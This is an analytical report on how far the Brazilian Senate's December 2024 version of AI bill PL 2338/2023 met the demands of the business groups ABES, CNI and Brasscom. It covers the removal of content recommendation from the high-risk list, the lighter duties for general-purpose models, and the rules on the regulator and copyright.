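# How far the Senate's December 2024 AI bill in Brazil reflected industry demands

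## The bill and what industry asked for before the vote

PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, "bill") would give Brazil a general law on artificial intelligence. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023. On 10 December 2024 the Senate approved a much longer, rewritten version and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. Business groups had spent more than a year trying to change the bill. For example, they got social media feeds removed from the list of high-risk systems, but the copyright rules they opposed stayed in. How far the Senate gave industry what it wanted depends on what industry had asked for and which earlier draft the approved version is compared with.

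### How the bill sorts AI systems

As in the European Union's AI Act, a company's duties under the bill grow with the harm its system could do. Paula Guedes, a researcher with the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, explained the scheme to senators on 2 July 2024, according to the Senado Federal's transcript of the AI committee's 18th meeting (2024). A company first carries out a preliminary assessment, a simplified check of its own system's risk class. Business witnesses had called this step censorship. Guedes answered that the check blocks nothing by itself and only determines which duties apply.

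Article 13 bans systems that pose excessive risk, including autonomous weapons. Article 14 lists the purposes that make a system high-risk, which means it is legal but subject to extra duties. Congresso em Foco, a political news site, gives critical infrastructure, selection processes, the courts and health care as examples. In an opinion article for Brasil de Fato, the researchers Jonas Valente and Helena Martins write that the duties include algorithmic impact assessments (which analyze a system's effects on fundamental rights and ways to limit harm), steps against discriminatory bias, and making results explainable.

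The bill sets out duties for general-purpose and generative AI, meaning systems built on models that can do many different tasks, in a separate section. Article 15 lets regulators add new uses to the high-risk list after weighing criteria such as large-scale deployment or harm to vulnerable groups. Those regulators form the SIA, a national network that Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate.

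### From the jurists' draft to the floor vote

The bill grew out of a commission of jurists that the Senate presidency set up in 2022. Their draft supplied most of the 2023 text, according to Gomes's *Parecer* (2024), the committee report. Senator Eduardo Gomes was the rapporteur, who writes the committee's version of a bill and rules on amendments. The committee, known as the CTIA, dates from 15 August 2023 and also had to consider several older AI bills. One of them, PL 21/2020, had already passed the Chamber. It had ten articles and left regulation to existing sector bodies.

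Gomes rewrote the text repeatedly. According to the official record of the bill, the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), he read one version to the committee on 4 July 2024, and the committee put off its decision five days later. Brasil de Fato attributed the delay to the committee's chair, Carlos Viana, and named the industry confederation CNI, Google and Meta among those resisting the bill. Valente and Martins, who are critics of industry, blame the failed July vote on lobbying by CNI and technology companies and on resistance from the right.

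On 28 November Gomes read out a new version of the bill, the November draft. The CTIA was to vote on 3 December, but the meeting was postponed to 5 December, and Gomes filed revised texts on both days. By then the bill had received almost 200 amendments. The CTIA approved it without a roll call after a deal between party groups, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported.

The floor vote on 10 December was also symbolic, so nobody counted individual votes and opponents declared their position. Congresso em Foco named three opponents: Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho and Eduardo Girão. The official record also lists Magno Malta. Senators had filed 45 more amendments for the floor. They withdrew 14, Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31, and the only recorded change was a wording adjustment in article 44. Any gains industry made after the November draft therefore came almost entirely in the week before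 the committee vote.

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. A later technical note by CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, describes it as still pending there.

### Three business groups

ABES, the association of software companies, represents about 2,000 firms, most of them small. It says in a position paper of 2 December 2024 that these firms bring in roughly 80% of the revenue of Brazil's software and services sector (ABES, 2024). Brasscom represents companies in information and communication technology and digital technologies. Its executive president, Affonso Nina, was on the speakers' list for a CTIA hearing in October 2023, according to the transcript of the 10th meeting (Senado Federal, 2023). Brasscom's clearest dated statement of its position before the vote is *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), a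 joint business note on copyright addressed to the committee's senators on 3 December.

A representative of CNI, the National Confederation of Industry, told senators on 1 July 2024 that he spoke for 247,000 industrial firms with more than five employees, according to the Senado Federal's transcript of the 17th meeting (2024). Most of these firms use AI but do not sell it. At a hearing on 4 September, CNI's lawyer, Christina Aires, explained that factory owners feared new paperwork for AI systems that threaten nobody's rights, because the machines communicate only with other machines and use no personal data, according to the Senado Federal's transcript of the 22nd meeting (2024). Aires also welcomed the committee's pause after July. She said little about feeds and training data, which take up much of the ABES paper.

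The groups differed over the regulator too. Aires wanted each sector's own agency to oversee AI in that sector, and doubted that one authority would have the staff or money to regulate everybody. ABES had once taken a similar position. With 35 other bodies, it signed an undated open letter, *Diretrizes e alternativas para o debate sobre o Marco Regulatório*, which opposed a central AI regulator with power to make rules and impose penalties. Neither CNI nor Brasscom signed it. By December ABES was complaining that the executive's powers were too broad, but it did not ask in its paper for the SIA to be abolished.

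That fits a wider retreat from trying to replace the bill. At the July hearing, ABES director Marcelo Almeida had suggested starting again from PL 21/2020 or from a 22-article substitute by Senator Marcos Pontes. Five months later, ABES was proposing article-by-article edits to Gomes's text.

### The demands

The ABES paper is the most useful source for comparing the bill with industry demands because it cites specific articles and, for some demands, states what ABES would accept instead. It says its examples are not exhaustive. The first six demands below come from this paper, and their article numbers refer to the November draft. The rest come from CNI's requests of 4 September 2024.

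1. Take content recommendation off the high-risk list. On 2 December 2024 ABES asked for the deletion of item XIII of article 14, which covered the curation, spread, recommendation and distribution of content. ABES read this as a route to government control over online speech, since the executive branch would choose the body that regulated it.

2. End or narrow the regulators' power to lengthen the list. ABES wanted article 15 gone altogether. Failing that, it asked for a clause under which content recommendation could return to the list only through a specific law. CNI had already told the September hearing that any risk lists should be exhaustive, in other words closed.

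3. Remove the references to information integrity from the opening provisions of articles 31 and 42. The term means an information environment that offers reliable, diverse and accurate information and promotes freedom of expression. In the same paper of 2 December, ABES also wanted the neighbouring mentions of freedom of expression, access to information and democratic pluralism struck out.

4. Confine the duties on generative AI to high-risk uses. ABES argued on 2 December that articles 29 and 30 treated every generative system as dangerous whatever people did with it. It also objected to the definition of systemic risk, which covered possible adverse effects with significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. ABES preferred international definitions, such as the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs in the US executive order on AI. FLOPs here are a count of the arithmetic operations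 used to train a model, so the test would turn on a model's size and not on its effects.

5. Regulate uses and not the technology. ABES proposed, also on 2 December, replacing "high-risk systems" with "high-risk uses" throughout articles 14 to 16. It compared the existing approach to restricting a chemical compound because it can do harm, without regard to its possible use in medicine.

6. Move copyright to another bill. If senators refused, the ABES paper of 2 December set out a fallback: drop the duty in article 62 to identify each work used in training, allow data mining for commercial purposes under article 63, and delete the payments to rights holders in articles 64 and 65. The joint note that Brasscom published a day later concerned the same chapter.

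7. Require a preliminary assessment only where a system's risk class is in doubt. Aires made this request for CNI on 4 September 2024. If the lists were closed, she reasoned, most companies would know where they stood without an assessment.

8. Leave regulation to the sector agencies. This was CNI's answer, at the same hearing, to the danger of a central authority and a sector agency issuing overlapping rules.

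9. Restrict the law's reach. CNI asked on 4 September that the law leave out everything below high risk, and that duties begin only when a product enters the market. ABES's version in December was a little wider: it would have applied the law to high-risk and excessive-risk systems and to general-purpose models.

ABES's demands are not all consistent. It asked for article 15 to be deleted, but under its fifth demand it also proposed new wording for the article, which would still have the SIA regulate how the list classifies high-risk uses. Its version of article 16 would let regulators add new uses after public participation and an analysis of regulatory impact. ABES probably asked for deletion as an opening position and would have accepted a more constrained regulator. Earlier comments that ABES (2024) published in May support this reading. In them, a business forum said it was considerable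 progress that a preliminary text left the regulation of high-risk systems to later rules.

ABES also asked for the text to mature before the committee voted, noting that the vote was scheduled for three working days after the new draft appeared. It rejected the argument that the Chamber could fix any faults later, because nobody could guarantee that. The committee voted three days after the paper's date.

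### How to tell whether the Senate met a demand

A demand is met if the text of 10 December makes the change that industry requested, or another with the same effect. It is partly met if the Senate adopted a fallback or weakened the disputed rule without removing it, and refused if the rule survived in substance. The starting point is the November draft, because ABES was trying to change that text. CNI's demands need more care because Aires was speaking in September about an earlier version, and Gomes could have addressed some of her points before November.

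The starting point of the comparison can change how much industry appears to have gained. Valente and Martins report that the November draft had already dropped most of the protections for workers in article 58, including measures against mass dismissals, and that CNI had been pressing for this. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), a civil-society statement supporting the November draft, also regrets setbacks on workers' rights. The loss of these protections counts as a gain for CNI if the comparison starts in July, but does not show up if it starts in November.

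Copyright shows the opposite effect. Gomes's summary of the 2023 bill describes 45 articles in nine chapters, none devoted to copyright. Compared with that bill, the copyright chapter is a new burden that industry failed to prevent, which is worse for industry than failing to have an old one removed. Industry's complaints also changed. In a note that ABES (2023) hosted in November 2023, the main objection was to the bill's regime of liability and penalties, which the note ranked among the strictest in the world. Liability is not one of the four headings in the December paper.

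Article numbers are unreliable for comparing versions of the bill. At the September hearing, the lawyer Luis Fernando Prado placed the copyright rules at "articles 60 and following", while ABES placed them at articles 62 to 65 in December. A provision that seems to have been removed may only have moved, so the comparison has to match rules by what they do.

Even if a change exactly matched an industry demand, that would not show why the Senate made it, because others wanted some of the same things. According to Valente and Martins, digital platforms and supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro both attacked the rules on recommended content, and the federal government began pushing for a weaker bill in the last days of negotiation, after its economic and industry ministries joined the talks. They suspect that business groups were behind the ministries' position but cite no evidence for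 it.

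## Content recommendation removed from the high-risk list

The high-risk list in the November draft included AI systems that curate, spread, recommend and automatically distribute content (article 14, item XIII). In practice, this meant the algorithms that YouTube, Google, X, TikTok and Meta use to choose what people see, as the Brazilian news outlet Núcleo reported in the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024). Gomes deleted the item before the committee vote, as ABES had asked. He also added an article that stops regulators from reversing the deletion on their own.

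### What the item would have required

Gomes justified deleting item XIII by calling it too generic. He described it as covering the AI systems "of internet applications", a phrase that could include almost any website or app. But Data Privacy Brasil's statement of 3 December 2024 described a narrower rule about algorithms that hold people's attention and time.

High-risk status gives people affected by a system the right to have its decisions, recommendations or predictions explained, to contest the results and to ask for a human review. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, an analysis for Data Privacy Brasil, add that the company must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before the system reaches the market and publish the conclusions. But companies can withhold trade secrets, and their duties to the people affected depend on what is technically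 feasible.

Under the November draft, a company running a video app that ranks clips by how long each user is likely to watch would have had to study in advance how the feed could affect fundamental rights. It might have found that teenagers who watched one dieting video were soon shown more extreme ones, and it would then have had to explain what it was doing about the problem. A user could have asked why the app kept recommending such videos, contested the recommendations and asked for a person to review them. Staff could not check every recommendation in a feed, so the company would probably have offered something simpler, such as a general explanation and a way to reset the recommendations.

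Under the Senate text, a feed is not high-risk just because it recommends videos. The company running it must still tell users that they are dealing with an automated system, protect their personal data and avoid unlawful discrimination, because those duties apply at every risk level. But it does not have to assess the feed's effects on fundamental rights, and users have no right under the bill to an explanation or a human review. Other AI systems at the company could still be high-risk, such as one that screens job applicants.

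### The changes before the committee vote

Senators Marcos Rogério (the leader of the opposition), Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas filed amendments against item XIII on 2 December, the date of the ABES paper. Gomes accepted Mecias de Jesus's amendment 165, Lucas's amendment 183 and part of Marcos Rogério's amendment 153, according to the transcript of the committee's 5 December meeting, the Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). The Senado Federal's official record of the bill shows that he had accepted amendment 183 by 3 December, so he probably removed the item within a day of the amendments arriving.

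Regulators could have put feeds back on the list after the deletion, because article 15 lets them add new high-risk uses. One of the criteria they had to weigh was risk to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism. Gomes removed that criterion as well, again citing amendment 153. Regulators could still have relied on the remaining criteria, such as large-scale deployment, which applies to a popular video feed.

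Article 77 closes that route. It follows the wording of amendment 157, which Marcos Rogério also filed on 2 December but which Gomes added to his list of accepted amendments only on 5 December. Under the article, only "specific legislation" can regulate aspects of the circulation of online content that may affect freedom of expression, expressly including the use of AI to moderate and recommend content. If the ANPD concluded that video feeds were harming teenagers, it could not add them to the high-risk list, and Congress would have to pass a law. It is still arguable whether the article covers rules that do not affect expression, such as those on the personal data a feed may use.

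Article 77 gives companies more than the fallback clause ABES had proposed, because it also covers moderation and applies to regulation in general, not only to the high-risk list.

In his *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)* (2024), Senator Marcos Rogério based the new article on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which is part of Brazilian law. Under the covenant, a restriction on expression must have a clear basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. He argued that rules made below the level of a law fail the first condition. This is a reasonable argument for article 77, but it does not support deleting item XIII. That item listed recommendation systems in the bill itself, so the listing would have had a basis in law if Congress had passed it.

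Gomes also deleted article 31, which concerned generative AI, not feeds. It would have required developers to identify, analyze and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks before selling a generative system. The full list, quoted in Brasil de Fato, covered risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information. ABES had asked only for cuts to the wording on information and expression. Gomes's stated reason, protecting free expression, does not explain why he also dropped the duty to consider the environment and fundamental rights in general.

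### What remained of information integrity

Gomes removed information integrity from only parts of the bill. He rejected Marcos Rogério's amendment 154 and kept the closing words of article 42, saying they concerned the reporting of serious incidents. The concept also remained in the bill's foundations in article 2 and its definitions in article 4. Senator Esperidião Amin tried to remove the remaining references on the floor with amendment 201, but Gomes recommended rejecting that too. ABES therefore got nothing on article 42, although it got more than it asked for on article 31.

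Supporters of the concept disagreed about how much they had lost. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, told reporters that the principle was unharmed and called the deleted provision "a bit confusing". André Fernandes, whose research institute belongs to Coalizão Direitos na Rede, said the changes had watered down the bill but might have little effect, because information integrity was still one of its foundations. Judges and regulators can use a foundation to interpret the law, but it does not require developers to do anything before releasing a product, which article 31 would have done.

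### Whether the deleted rules threatened free speech

Gomes told the committee that item XIII was "excessively generic" and that its vagueness could have unwanted effects on important sectors. He added that nobody should ever be able to use the bill to limit freedom of expression. His complaint about breadth has some merit, because a rule about recommending and distributing content, taken literally, could cover a newspaper's list of related articles or a music app's playlists.

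But Gomes also rejected a narrower version of the item. Amendment 189, from Rogério Carvalho of the Workers' Party (PT), would have applied to services that distribute, prioritize, amplify or alter content on a large scale, if minors could use them or they affected minors' rights. Gomes replied that article 13 already protected minors by banning AI systems designed to produce or spread child sexual abuse material. That ban would not cover a feed that recommends harmful but legal videos to teenagers.

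Marcos Rogério objected to the idea of information integrity. He asked the committee who would have the power to decide what was reliable or accurate. He warned of a "ministry of truth" and said that the government had already set up a body to judge what counted as disinformation. As an example, he read out a phrase about protecting the reliability, precision and consistency of information, and said it had been removed. But Brasil de Fato's report lists the same phrase among the provisions that Gomes kept, so Marcos Rogério had won less than he suggested.

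Humberto Costa, a PT senator, called the disagreement artificial. He argued that the bill dealt with the companies that produce AI systems, not with people who spread false news, and that someone who asks an AI system to write an article should be able to expect accurate information. Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders similarly told Núcleo that the concept was about making systems more reliable, not about forcing platforms to moderate individual posts.

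These replies work well for article 31, because a developer can test how often a chatbot gets facts wrong without anyone judging what citizens write. They are weaker for item XIII, because a feed distributes what other people have said. A company under pressure to reduce risks to information integrity might well show some lawful posts to fewer users. The concept was vague, which made this harder to rule out. Even Rafael Zanatta, a director of Data Privacy Brasil who supported the bill, told Núcleo that specialists had no common understanding of what information integrity meant.

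Data Privacy Brasil had a better argument for keeping the item, which was that recommendation systems can harm the people who use them. A company can check whether its feed keeps children up at night or treats some groups worse than others without deciding which posts are true. The Senate could have kept feeds on the high-risk list for those reasons while removing information integrity from articles 15 and 31. The amendments that Gomes accepted linked the two questions.

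The organization supported the bill despite the deletions. Zanatta and Rielli listed them under possible setbacks but described the committee's agreement as very positive and urged the full Senate to approve the text.

### The floor debate of 10 December

On 5 December Randolfe had announced that he wanted to debate amendments 153 and 157 again on the floor. Costa filed three amendments the same day, two of them on this subject. Amendment 217 would have put internet applications back on the high-risk list, and amendment 218 would have restored article 31 and the deleted criterion in article 15. Gomes recommended rejecting both for the reasons he had given in committee, according to the floor transcript (Senado Federal, *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária*, 2024). No party requested a separate vote on either amendment, so they fell when the Senate approved the bill.

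Government senators seem to have accepted the removal of content recommendation from the high-risk list partly to protect the bill's copyright rules. Costa, one of them, said in his speech that he would have liked the bill to treat social networks as high-risk, but he called the text advanced and voted for it. He also welcomed the news that there would be no separate votes, because he considered the copyright rules fundamental and did not want anyone to reopen them.

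PT did request a separate vote on amendment 243, which Carvalho had filed with other senators. It was narrower than Costa's proposals. Gomes grouped it with an amendment by Damares Alves and described both as dealing with AI systems that pose risks to minors or involve explicit content without consent. The amendment may have revived Carvalho's earlier attempt to list services that minors use, but Gomes's description is too brief to confirm this. Gomes recommended rejection because he thought articles 13 to 16 already covered the subject.

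Amendment 243 had support well beyond PT, but Carvalho withdrew the request for a separate vote as part of a deal in which every party dropped its own requests, including one from the Liberal Party on copyright. Alves, a senator from the conservative Republicanos party who had backed the amendment, then told the Senate that its supporters had come under a lot of pressure that day, without saying from whom. She insisted that the aim was to protect children and not to restrict anyone's freedom. She said she was sad about the outcome but accepted it because the Chamber was already considering PL 2628/2022, a separate bill to protect children online.

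The Senate therefore made no further change on content recommendation. Because of the deal, no senator had to vote specifically on keeping it off the high-risk list.

### Who was behind the amendments

Senate sources told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies were drafting amendments for senators. The companies worked through associations, law firms and lobbying groups, according to Núcleo's article for the Rainforest Journalism Fund. They had opposed an earlier bill on fake news more openly, speaking out under their own names as well as collectively.

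Núcleo asked the Senate for the names of non-legislators who attended the sessions of 3 to 5 December. The Senate's security department refused, saying visitors' names were protected personal information. The Chamber of Deputies answers similar requests. The lists would have helped show which companies had representatives in the building that week, though not who wrote any particular amendment.

The sources' remark was about amendments in general, so it does not show that a company wrote amendment 153, 157, 165 or 183. The published text of amendment 157 carries only Marcos Rogério's signature. It resembles ABES's fallback, and both date from 2 December, so they could have come from a common draft. But a senator and a trade association that had followed the same debate for months could also have reached the same solution separately.

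Marcos Rogério had certainly been working on the question before ABES published its December paper. When Gomes rejected Costa's amendment 217, he mentioned earlier amendments on the same subject, including amendment 121, which the official record attributes to Marcos Rogério and dates to 3 July. Gomes did not accept amendment 121 in July or in November. The December paper therefore cannot have given Marcos Rogério the idea, though industry could have influenced him before July.

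Opposition senators also had their own political reasons. Marcos Rogério linked the AI bill to a case then before the Supreme Court on the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's main internet law, and argued that only elected representatives should regulate online speech. Eduardo Girão still warned of "disguised censorship" on 10 December, five days after the committee approved the text without item XIII. Lucas sounded more like the business groups when he told the committee that his main concern had been to avoid restrictions on innovation.

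Senators and business groups clearly wanted the same thing. Before the floor vote, Girão asked for another public debate and proposed speakers from eleven associations, including ABES, Brasscom and CNI. Pacheco refused, noting that the Senate had already held one in June. According to Núcleo, Gomes rejected proposals from CNI and the industry ministry but accepted Marcos Rogério's amendment on feeds. Industry may have done better on this demand because the opposition had its own reasons to support it.

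The immediate reason Gomes changed his mind is easier to establish. Brasil de Fato reported that he removed passages on information integrity so that the committee could approve the bill without a roll call. Carlos Viana, the committee's chair, told the Senate that he had suspended a session so that Gomes could take out points on social media that opponents objected to, and that he agreed with the opponents. Fernandes blamed pressure from Gomes's own political base, which he described as supporters of Bolsonaro.

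Reporters Without Borders blamed technology companies and far-right parties for the exclusion of content recommendation. The evidence of the parties' role is stronger, because senators described the deal in public. Lobbying probably strengthened the opposition's demands, but nobody has published evidence that Gomes would have kept item XIII without the lobbying.

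## Lighter duties for general-purpose models and risk assessment

ABES wanted the duties on generative AI to apply only to high-risk uses. The Senate text instead requires every developer of a general-purpose or generative system to assess the system's risks, but reserves the more expensive duties for systems with systemic risk. Gomes had already put that limit into the November draft, before ABES published its December paper. The same draft made the preliminary assessment voluntary for most companies, shortened the impact assessment and removed protections for workers. Industry gained more on these subjects before the final week than during it.

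### Which systems have which duties

Gomes's June 2024 report would have required developers of all general-purpose models to show before release, through tests with independent experts, that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity and the democratic process. Developers would also have needed a quality management system. These duties would have applied by default, though regulators could have simplified them.

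The November draft divided the duties between two articles. Article 29 covers all general-purpose and generative systems, whose developers must carry out a preliminary assessment "to identify their expected levels of risk, including potential systemic risk". Article 30 covers only systems "with systemic risk", a condition that Gomes, in *Complementação de Voto*, called a "filter" for additional duties.

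Article 30 is also milder than the June text for the developers it still covers. They must document their tests, as far as is appropriate and technically feasible, but they no longer have to involve independent experts or demonstrate that they reduced the risks.

| Duty | June 2024 report | November draft | Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out a preliminary assessment | All AI systems | All general-purpose and generative systems; optional for others | As in November |
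| Take measures to reduce foreseeable risks | All general-purpose models | All generative systems (article 31) | No separate duty |
| Document tests and remaining risks | All general-purpose models | Only with systemic risk | Only with systemic risk |
| Write technical documentation for companies that build on the model | All general-purpose models | Only with systemic risk | Only with systemic risk |
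| Publish a summary of the training data | Not among these duties | Only with systemic risk | Only with systemic risk |
| Cooperate with companies that use the model as a service | All developers offering one | All developers offering one | The same, to the extent of the developer's participation |
| Run a quality management system | All general-purpose models | No | No |

Gomes listed no change to articles 29 and 30 when he presented the committee text on 5 December, and senators left them unchanged in the floor vote. The Câmara dos Deputados' summary for deputies, *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, describes the same division in the text that reached the Chamber. It also lists a duty to identify synthetic content, which applies to generative systems with or without systemic risk.

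### Why ABES got only part of what it wanted

Systemic risk is a different test from high-risk use. Suppose millions of people use a model to write emails and summarize documents. Neither use is on the high-risk list, but regulators could still decide that the model poses a systemic risk, and its developer would then have all the duties in article 30. ABES's proposal would have exempted the developer from all of them.

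Articles 29 and 30 remained in the bill through the final week, so ABES did not get the changes it sought there. It benefited somewhat from the deletion of article 31, which had applied to every generative system regardless of its use. Gomes also softened article 32, on cooperation with companies that build on a model, by adding the words "to the extent of their participation".

Four late amendments would have limited the duties further. Mecias de Jesus filed amendments 163 and 164 and Izalci Lucas filed amendment 184 on 2 December, and Laércio Oliveira added amendment 198 the next day, according to the Senado Federal's official record. Gomes rejected all four. He told the committee that the text already made clear that the duties applied to systems with systemic risk, according to the Senado Federal's transcript of 5 December. That is true of article 30, but articles 29 and 32 have no such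 condition, so the developer of a small image generator must still assess the system.

Amendment 14, from Senator Alessandro Vieira, extended article 30 to generative systems, but the November draft of that article already named them. Gomes first listed the amendment as accepted in December, and he described the entry as a correction to his earlier lists. The amendment therefore added nothing in the final week, so its listing was not a late defeat for industry.

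### Why the compute threshold matters

Gomes did not adopt ABES's suggested threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. The bill still defines systemic risk by a system's possible effects on fundamental rights. *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (Batista, 2025), a presentation to the Chamber, quotes that definition, which contains no number, as the current text in July 2025.

A threshold would let a developer work out before training begins whether article 30 applies. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 operations, or 6 × 10^24. That is roughly a seventeenth of ABES's threshold, so article 30 would not apply.

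Under the bill's definition, the developer has to predict how people will use the model, what could go wrong and whether the effect on their rights would be "significant", a word the bill leaves undefined. The developer makes the first judgment in its preliminary assessment, so two companies with similar models could easily reach different conclusions. The ANPD can reclassify a system after hearing the company's defence.

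ABES's complaint about uncertainty was fair, but its threshold measures computing power, which is a poor predictor of some kinds of harm. A small model that produces fake nude images of real people would fall far below 10^26. The threshold would probably also have exempted nearly every model that Brazilian companies were building. The Senate could have presumed systemic risk above a certain amount of computing power and let regulators add smaller models that proved dangerous.

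### The preliminary assessment becomes voluntary

Most companies affected by the bill do not train large models. Under the June report, a start-up that built a customer service chatbot on another company's model, for example, would have had to carry out a preliminary assessment before selling the chatbot. Article 12 of the November draft says only that a company "may" do so. Gomes told senators that the assessment was "no longer mandatory", according to the Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), the transcript of the 28 November meeting.

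The start-up saves some staff time and perhaps a lawyer's fee by skipping the assessment. It still has reasons to do one, because regulators can take it into account when they set a penalty and can give the company priority in conformity checks. Regulators can also demand an assessment. Article 29 leaves some doubt about whether the start-up is exempt. The bill defines generative AI as a type of model, so the mandatory assessment probably falls on the company that made the model, but a regulator could argue that the chatbot is a generative system too.

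CNI had asked for the assessment to be mandatory only where a system's risk class was in doubt. Gomes went further, making it optional for most companies even in those cases. He attributed the change to Senator Mara Gabrilli's amendment 146, which mainly concerned health care. But he rejected amendment 135, which would have deleted the rules on preliminary assessment, because he considered the procedure important for classifying risk.

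A company with a high-risk system still has the duties that come with high risk even if it skips the preliminary assessment. The June report required an impact assessment when the preliminary assessment found a system to be high-risk. The November draft requires an impact assessment whenever the system or its use is high-risk, whether or not the company has done a preliminary assessment, so a careless start-up could break the law without realizing it.

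### A shorter impact assessment

If an electricity company uses the chatbot to answer questions about bills, the system is not high-risk. If it uses the chatbot to decide who can get or keep an electricity supply, it probably is, because the high-risk list includes systems that evaluate eligibility for essential services. Someone then has to produce an algorithmic impact assessment.

The June report required assessors to have technical, scientific, regulatory and legal knowledge, and it let regulators insist on an outside team. Assessors had to estimate how many people the system might affect and set targets for managing the remaining risks. Where harm might be irreversible, they had to consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. The company also had to involve affected groups whenever possible.

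The November draft requires less. The assessment must cover at least the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures to reduce harm and how well those measures work. Public participation is no longer the default, and regulators decide when it is necessary. The start-up could save the cost of outside specialists and a consultation, but it would still have to finish the assessment before release and keep it up to date.

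Gomes linked these cuts to ten amendments from six senators, which he partially accepted to remove "excessive" requirements. In December he rejected four more amendments on the two kinds of assessment, saying he had already loosened the rules considerably out of respect for economic freedom.

An earlier amendment that Jesus (2024) signed on 12 June would have placed the duty to assess impact on suppliers and developers. Laércio Oliveira proposed the same wording, which suggests that somebody circulated a draft but does not show who did. The change would have helped companies that use AI but do not make it, such as most of CNI's members. Gomes did not fully adopt the idea. The November draft puts the duty on the developer or the company using the system, depending on their roles.

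### Research and testing before release

The November draft also widened the exemption for research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Gomes credited the change to amendments 78 and 94, from Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira. A start-up could build a prototype and test it on invented conversations without following the bill's rules, which would save it compliance work on products it may never sell.

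The exemption does not cover testing in real conditions, such as letting the chatbot talk to actual customers. Laws on consumers, personal data, the environment and copyright still apply. In December Gomes accepted amendment 190, from Efraim Filho, to make clear that those laws cover all the exempt activities, not just tests in real conditions.

CNI wanted the law's duties to begin only when a product entered the market. The exemption comes close to that, but a company that plans to release a high-risk system must still prepare its documentation and impact assessment during development. Gomes rejected two amendments from Lucas that would have excluded the design and development stages from the law. He also refused CNI's request to exclude all systems below high risk, telling the committee that the bill needed a minimum set of rights and obligations for all systems.

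### Protections for workers

The November draft dropped the measures against mass layoffs and the right of workers to take part in impact assessments. Zanatta and Rielli say Gomes made both changes in response to CNI's requests. They describe a dispute in which the union federation CUT and the technology workers' federation Fenadados opposed CNI and Fiesp, São Paulo's industry federation.

Under Article 58, regulators must now work with the Ministry of Labour to write guidelines meant to reduce the risk of job losses, improve health and safety, and support collective bargaining. On 28 November Gomes added training programmes for workers. In the final week he rejected an amendment from Marcos Rogério against the remaining protections. He also rejected amendments on the subject from two PT senators, Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho. He said the article gave minimum guarantees and left the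 government to develop the policy.

Suppose a bank replaces 300 call-centre employees with the start-up's chatbot. The guidelines might encourage retraining, but article 58 places no duty on the bank. If the bank uses AI to decide which employees to dismiss, however, those employees can ask for an explanation and a human review, because systems used to hire, evaluate or dismiss people remain on the high-risk list. Gomes rejected an amendment from Lucas that would have removed these systems from the list.

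CNI's influence is more plausible here than on most other changes, because Valente and Martins give a similar account and Gomes was open about trying to satisfy the confederation. On 4 July he told senators he had met many demands, and he singled out CNI, according to the Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). But he was talking about industrial development, not layoffs, and nobody has published a CNI request that matches the deleted wording.

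### Whether the lighter rules are proportionate

Gomes argued that making rules too early can stifle innovation, but making them too late can allow irreparable harm. He proposed regulating uses of AI more than the technology itself and relying less on checks before release. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), which campaigned for a strong law, also supports concentrating the heaviest duties on companies that create the greatest risks. The argument is convincing for a start-up whose chatbot answers questions about bills, because a compulsory assessment would mostly confirm that the risk is low.

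The argument for lighter duties is less convincing for the companies that make the underlying models. They know how they trained a model and can test it before anyone builds on it, while a start-up that uses the model can test it only to a limited extent. The June report required independent experts to take part in the developer's testing. Under the Senate text, the developer first decides whether its own model poses a systemic risk, and if it decides the model does not, article 30 does not require it to document any tests. Regulators can overrule the developer, but they first have to discover a problem.

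The lighter rules for developers could also leave the start-up with more work. The June report would have made every developer of a general-purpose model write documentation to help other companies comply. Article 30 requires this only for models with systemic risk. If the electricity company began using the chatbot to decide who gets electricity, the start-up might need to know how the developer had trained and tested the model. It could ask the developer, which must cooperate under article 32 but could withhold trade secrets.

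## The regulator, open list and copyright rules that stayed, and the response after the vote

Regulators would settle many of the questions that the lighter duties leave open, such as whether a developer was right to decide that its model poses no systemic risk. Business had tried to limit the regulators' powers, close the list of high-risk uses and take copyright out of the bill. Gomes moved a long way towards CNI's position on how the regulators divide their work, but he conceded little on the list and kept the main copyright rules.

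### How the SIA divides the work

The 2023 bill left the executive to name one authority to enforce the law nationwide. By mid-2024 Gomes had replaced that plan with the SIA, in which existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields. The ANPD coordinates them and writes general rules on shared matters, such as impact assessments. It also regulates activities that no sector agency covers.

The electricity agency, Aneel, would presumably oversee an electricity company that used a chatbot to decide who gets a supply. The ANPD would oversee a clothes shop that used the same chatbot to screen job applicants, because clothes shops have no sector agency. Most software companies don't have one either, so the arrangement benefits a power company or a drug maker more than a typical member of ABES.

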